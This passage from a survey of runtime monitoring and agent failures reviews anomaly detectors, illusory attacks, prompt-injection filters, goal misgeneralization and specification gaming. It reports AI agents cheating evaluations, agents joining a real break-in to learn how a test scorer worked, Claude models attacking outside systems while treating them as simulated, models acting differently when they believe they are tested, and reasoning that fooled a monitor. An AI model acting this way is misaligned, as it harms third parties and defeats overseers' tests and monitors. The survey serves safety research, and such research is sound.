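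Setting the threshold is a further problem when a detector moves to a new environment. RIQN needs separate tuning for each one. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, derive the threshold from the agent's own world model. Let $z$ be the model's internal estimate of the situation, $h$ its memory of the past, $h_0$ an empty memory and $x$ the new image. An observation counts as normal if

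$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0,x)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are the same. The left side measures how far the new image departs from the predictions of a model with memory of the past, and the right side measures how much the image helps a model without memory. In an unfamiliar situation, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the inequality fails.

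This rule reportedly outperformed RIQN in gridworlds, Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite when tested with changes such as new lava or invisible cars. It needed no environment-specific tuning, but it did need a separate world model for each environment, so the results show that the method transfers, not that a trained detector does.

Prediction errors can also rise when nothing is wrong. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these errors typically grow late in an episode, especially near the end or when objects touch, which can trigger an alarm even when an anomaly has had no effect.

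### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

An agent can also misbehave on ordinary inputs because its designers chose the wrong reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic controller rewarded for high average speed instead of short journeys. A large network learned to stop the cars it controlled from joining the main road. Traffic there moved faster, but the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

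They tested detectors that compare a suspect policy with a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable. At each step of a run, the detector measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Its suspicion score is either the average or the range of these differences.

No detector worked well on all five tasks. One that used the average scored 0.89 on a traffic task but 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on a task about managing COVID-19 restrictions. One that used the range scored 0.88 on the COVID-19 task but 0.57 on another traffic task. The detectors were probably tested on few policies, since all the COVID-19 scores are multiples of 1/42, as they would be with six policies of one kind and seven of the other. Even so, a developer with a new task would have little basis for choosing between the detectors.

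### Attacks that look normal

Detectors that look for inconsistencies have a basic limitation, which Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Illusory Attacks*. An attacker can choose false observations that are consistent with one another and with the agent's actions. Let $\rho(\cdot)$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent would normally see and do in a run, and $\rho(\cdot,\nu)$ the distribution under an attack $\nu$. An *illusory attack* lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while satisfying

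$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho(\cdot)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot,\nu)\big)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how detectable the attack is, not how much it changes each observation. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the attack is *perfect*, and no detector that relies only on the agent's observations and actions can do better than chance.

In a simplified version of Franzmeyer and colleagues' example, each episode starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. The agent sees the state and earns 1 point if it picks the matching action, so it normally earns 1 point per episode. An ordinary attacker always shows it the wrong state, which reduces its average to 0. But the agent now sees A two-thirds of the time instead of a third. The divergence between the attacked and normal distributions is $\tfrac13\ln 2$, or about 0.23, per episode, so after 13 episodes the agent would typically have evidence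 of about 20 to 1 that something was wrong.

A perfect illusory attacker shows B whenever the true state is A, and shows A in half of the episodes that start in B. The agent then sees A in

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$$

of episodes, exactly as usual, so it can't detect the attack however many episodes it watches. It earns a point only in the episodes that the attacker leaves alone, for an average of 1/3. A policy that ignored its observations and always picked the action for B would average 2/3, so a more cautious policy can sometimes help where detection can't.

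The same idea works in *CartPole*. The attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, with the pole leaning left instead of right. It then simulates how the mirrored pole would respond to the agent's actions and shows the agent the result, so the agent observes a pole balancing normally while the real one falls.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers to keep the divergence small. They tested these attackers against PEDM with a cumulative sum, set to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. The table compares them with Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker for MuJoCo, under the same limit on changes to observations.

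| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, earlier attack | Detected | Reward, illusory attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |

The illusory attacks did less damage, but they were nearly indistinguishable from normal episodes. People did no better at spotting them in a small study, where ten participants judged 32% of the illusory attacks to be suspicious, compared with 34% of normal videos and 81% of the earlier attacks.

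These attackers see the true state and control everything the agent observes, as did Sun and colleagues' attackers, who replaced whole images. A second sensor outside their control might therefore expose them. They also have to know how the environment behaves. Against a real machine, that would mean predicting realistic sensor readings, the same problem that limits visual foresight. The result shows that consistency checks can't be sufficient by themselves, but not that anyone could carry out such an attack on a car.

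### One monitor in five domains

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) report the most direct test of whether a detector keeps working elsewhere. They took programs that AI coding agents had written to play games or do other tasks, changed each program's environment, and counted a failure when the program lost more than half of its normal performance.

Their general monitor watches 20 normal runs of a program, learns the usual range of several statistics, and raises an alarm when a later run falls outside those ranges. They finalized its rules on the Atari-style game *Seaquest* and applied them unchanged to the arcade game *Kangaroo*, the survival game *Craftax*, a simulated web service that needs the right number of servers, and AppWorld, where the program uses simulated apps to compile a daily report.

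| Domain | Failures | Failures missed | Alarms after changes the program coped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 18% | 58% |
| Web service | 25 | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 100% |

The monitor transferred well to *Kangaroo* and the web service, where it raised false alarms in at most 3% of unchanged runs. In *Craftax*, it caught every failure only because its alarm was almost always on, including on 68% of unchanged days. In AppWorld, it missed most failures because the changes affected the format and structure of data that its statistics didn't record.

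Even where it worked, the monitor detected change more reliably than harm. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when successes fall below half their normal average, missed 7% to 9% of failures in the first three domains and raised far fewer needless alarms. But the rule requires a program to detect whether it has succeeded, and the AppWorld programs could not do this.

Checks written for the task did better there. Cao and colleagues told OpenAI's Codex that its checks were the only way to call it back for repairs. Codex then wrote AppWorld checks that compared answers from independent sources, and these checks missed none of 122 failures. Checks written by three open models with the same instructions still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

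*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also found uneven results when it applied one kind of monitor to several sets of language-model agent runs. The monitor follows an agent's steps and looks for patterns such as loops. It worked on some airline customer-service tasks but raised too many alarms on retail ones, and the paper concludes that the monitor needs separate tuning for such datasets.

### Aircraft cameras and robot arms

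A camera system on a vehicle can fail on familiar images and succeed on unfamiliar ones, so detecting unfamiliarity is only a rough substitute for detecting errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which studies a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

Dario and colleagues combine three monitors for an aircraft vision system. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. Another compares four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, with the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the detection network itself. Fog or blur doesn't change the aircraft's position or angle, so the first monitor can't detect it. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as errors on familiar-looking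 data, which only the third monitor is designed to catch. The detectors that look for unfamiliar dynamics in MuJoCo are most like the second monitor, so good results in MuJoCo are weak evidence that a similar monitor would catch an attack on a car or drone camera.

Monitors for robot arms have had encouraging results. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel, one of them a vision-language model. Given only successful runs and a description of the task, it caught over 97% of failures in simulation and on real robots. *SentryVLA* (2026) measures how unusual a vision-language-action model's internal state is. It flagged 159 of 600 simulated runs, and 156 of those were failures, but it missed another 103 failures.

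### Filters for prompt injection

Four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked are filters, separate models that read incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. The table shows how an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro performed with each filter.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
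| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced even the fixed attack's success. Protect AI and PIGuard reduced it more, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PIGuard may therefore have done better against the search attack partly because it blocked a lot of harmless text. It is unclear how much protection would remain at a false-alarm rate users would accept.

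The search attack received the filter's score after every attempt, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. But people in the competition, who did not know whether a defence was present, also got hundreds of injections past the filters. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages. One said that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a temporary file. Like an illusory attack, it contained nothing out of place in normal use, although nobody had calculated a divergence to achieve this.

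Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, because they are easy to add and block some attacks.

### How often is an alarm right?

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy in a new setting may become much less useful if attacks are rarer there. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean inputs, and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95, and 999,900 clean inputs, of which it flags 9,999. The chance that an alarm is right is

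$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%.$$

For alarms to be right half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

Tests in games can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Lin and colleagues attacked half of all time steps when they measured detection. At that rate, the detector in the example would be right about 99% of the time. The robot runs in *SentryVLA* also had an unusually high failure rate of 43%. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its alarms would be right, instead of 98%.

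False alarms are harder to tolerate when a system makes decisions frequently. At 15 frames per second, as in Lin and colleagues' games, a 1% false-alarm rate means nine false alarms a minute. A cumulative sum can reduce the number by requiring several suspicious frames before raising an alarm, but this delays detection, and it helps less when the same glare or smudge affects many frames in a row.

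The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. In Mohan and colleagues' traffic simulator, an attack detector harmed one driving agent far more than the attack did. Calling a coding agent to inspect a web service is less risky. Cao and colleagues simulated ten-day deployments in which programs achieved 63% of their normal value without repairs and 89% when the general monitor could call for one. Even if each call meant losing a full day's work, the figure was 81%. But the environment changed in every deployment, and a service that rarely changes would gain much less from the same monitor.

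## Do failures that need no attacker carry over?

Agents also fail without an attacker. Some break down, as Atari agents do when the picture gets brighter or rotates slightly. Others keep their skills but do the wrong thing, which can be harder to notice and more harmful. For example, a robot that moves efficiently to the wrong place may do much more damage than one that gets stuck.

### The coin at the end of the level

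In the platform game *CoinRun*, the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

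This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent stays competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Training therefore did not favor reaching the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

This failure may not show in the score alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested each policy on 50,000 levels with moved coins.

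| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues two possible goals | 65.42% |
| Agent that pursues the goal a person picked | 71.70% |

The trained agent's 59% success rate is little evidence that it seeks the coin, because a policy that ignores the coin does almost as well. The coin often lies in that policy's path. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

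The last two rows show their proprietary method, which compares images from the new levels with the training images and proposes two goals that would explain the original rewards. A person can then pick the right one. The method needs no rewards from the new levels, but it needs images from them, so it can't help an agent the first time conditions change.

More varied training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much less common, and raising that share reduced it further. The original levels already had many different layouts, so the variety has to involve the feature that misleads the agent. The amount needed differs between games. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide unless the cheese could be anywhere in quite a large region around that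 corner.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations for an agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent was pursuing some goal $R$, or it was following a fixed rule $d$ that has no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a gridworld, this test put the probability of goal-directed behavior above 99.9% for paths leading to the goal's old location and at 7% for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it has little use for a car or a language model.

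### From gridworlds to language models

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. Gopher behaved correctly with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. They had instructed it in the prompt to answer once it knew all the values, but every example included at least one question.

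This mistake is harmless, but it shows that the failure doesn't require reinforcement learning or a game. Fei and colleagues saw a more practical version of the problem when they asked robot models for a different object and the models reached for the usual one.

Shah and colleagues also show that short tests can miss the problem. In one of their gridworlds, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and so gathered fewer apples. A 25-step test would not have revealed this. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did as well as those trained in 200-step episodes.

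### Staying stopped because the car has stopped

Agents that learn by imitation can pick up the wrong rule too. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that learns from recordings of the driver can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. But when the model is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes. This error is called *causal confusion* because the model relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of on the action's cause.

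De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in Atari games and MuJoCo by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's observations. Experts often repeat an action, so knowing the previous one makes the next easier to predict. But imitators given this information performed worse when acting on their own.

In driving, the car's own speed can have the same effect as the dashboard light. Codevilla and colleagues called this the *inertia problem* in 2019, after finding that imitation-trained cars in the CARLA simulator sometimes stopped and failed to start again. Suppose a recording contains ten images per second and the driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. Only one of the 300 images shows the driver setting off. A model that keeps every stationary car stationary would be right 99.7% of the time, but it would never leave the light. In a closed loop, staying stopped keeps the car's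 speed at zero, and that speed leads the model to stay stopped again.

Hiding the speedometer only partly solves the problem, because a model that receives several recent images can infer the speed from them. Causal confusion is one of the better-supported parallels between games and driving, since the same mechanism appears in both. However, the driving evidence here comes from simulation, and a commercial car may have separate rules that make it start moving when the light turns green.

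### High scores by unintended means

In *specification gaming*, the agent earns a high score, but the score doesn't capture what its designers wanted. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal, by contrast, scores badly even on the reward used to train it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a garden where the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. Stepping into a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the agent can earn more that way than by watering them. A better-known example comes from a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident*, cyberwarrior76 writes that the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course and found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three repeatedly. The boat caught fire and never completed a lap, but the agent scored 20% more than a human who finished the race.

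The tricks themselves rarely transfer, because each depends on a particular flaw. The navigation models that learned to slide along simulated walls gained nothing from it on a real robot. But the tendency to exploit flaws does appear in current language-model agents, and it makes their abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success (eWeek, 2026). METR considers its test unreliable at the latter length.

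The boat agent received its points directly, whereas language-model agents may have to guess how a test works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test, many of which had accidentally been given impossible tasks. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and this mistake helped turn cheating on a test into an attack on another company.

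Anthropic tested whether a habit of cheating can lead to more serious misconduct. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident and ran eight of its production models in it, along with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating. The production models never attacked the simulated company, but the version trained to cheat did in 38% of runs. Tests of the boat agent could not have revealed this risk because the agent could only steer a boat.

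### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

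Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for a software update after more than a dozen incidents in closed construction zones (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). A second recall, in November, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A separate recall dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The June update evidently did not cover every case, although the November incidents may have had a different cause.

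A car that drives competently along a closed lane resembles the agent that runs past the coin, because both do something that is usually right. But the reports don't explain why the cars entered closed lanes. They may not have detected the barriers, or they may have detected them but misjudged which lanes were closed. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system can achieve the intended goal in the new situation, so if the cars couldn't recognise the closure, this was a failure of ability instead. The two kinds of failure need different repairs, and the incidents alone don't show which one occurred.

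The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police (Safe Home Alabama, 2026). Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported in November that this comparison shows 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that other companies don't disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

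These comparisons don't measure how well the cars handle closed lanes. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, so a crash rate would miss it. The reports don't give a more useful rate, which is the number of wrong entries divided by the number of closures the cars encountered. The average also doesn't show that the cars make similar decisions, so if one misreads a closure, others that arrive under the same conditions are likely to misread it too.

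### Models that treated the internet as a simulation

Between January and the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic analyses four such incidents. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search doesn't give a failure rate, because few of those runs would have combined real internet access with a task that rewards breaking into systems.

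In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. During the run, the model generally described its surroundings as simulated and clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

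The model's training may help explain this. Many of the training tasks used mock websites and applications, and the model occasionally justified reckless behaviour by pointing out, correctly, that nothing was real. Anthropic suggests that models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. This would resemble CoinRun, where going right worked until someone moved the coin. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

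A mistaken belief also does not fully explain the failure. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

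Timing also mattered. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A test of a few steps can therefore overstate how well an instruction would work in a long run, much as 25 steps were too few to reveal the gridworld agents' preference for shields.

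Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but wrongly assumed that the test's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

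As in CoinRun, more varied training seems to help. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 with additional tasks that teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. This version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of some of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and now considers this a mistake.

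### Beliefs about being tested

CoinRun gave good reason to expect that a competent agent would follow a rule that had always worked in training, even where the rule no longer applied, and the boat race gave good reason to expect that agents would exploit a badly chosen score. Researchers could not predict from either result which rule or flaw would matter in a car or a language model, or how often.

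The game experiments also left out the possibility that an agent suspects it is being tested, which now affects almost every safety test. A CoinRun agent doesn't consider whether it is in a test, so it plays the same way in an experiment as anywhere else. Ordinary training never taught the simple TrojAI agents to behave well only while someone was watching. A language model can look for signs of a test in dates, company names and security certificates, and then act on its conclusion.

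Suppose that a model treats its situation as fake with probability $q$, and that it does harm at rate $h_{\text{fake}}$ when it does so and $h_{\text{real}}$ otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{harm})=q\,h_{\text{fake}}+(1-q)\,h_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a model does harm in 40% of the situations it treats as fake and 2% of those it treats as real. If it treats 75% of test runs as fake, it does harm in 30.5% of them. If it treats only 5% of real situations as fake, its rate of harm there is 3.9%, but if it treats 75% of them as fake, the rate is the same as in the test. A developer who sees only the test result can't tell which rate to expect. A model that behaves better when it treats a situation as a test would instead look safer than it is.

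Over 150 runs of Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions. In every harmful run, the model correctly indicated that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models are probably safer than Mythos 5, but these percentages don't measure how often the models would attack a real system.

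Even a model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what it believes. In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong because the explanation relied on what the models wrote. Such reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't.
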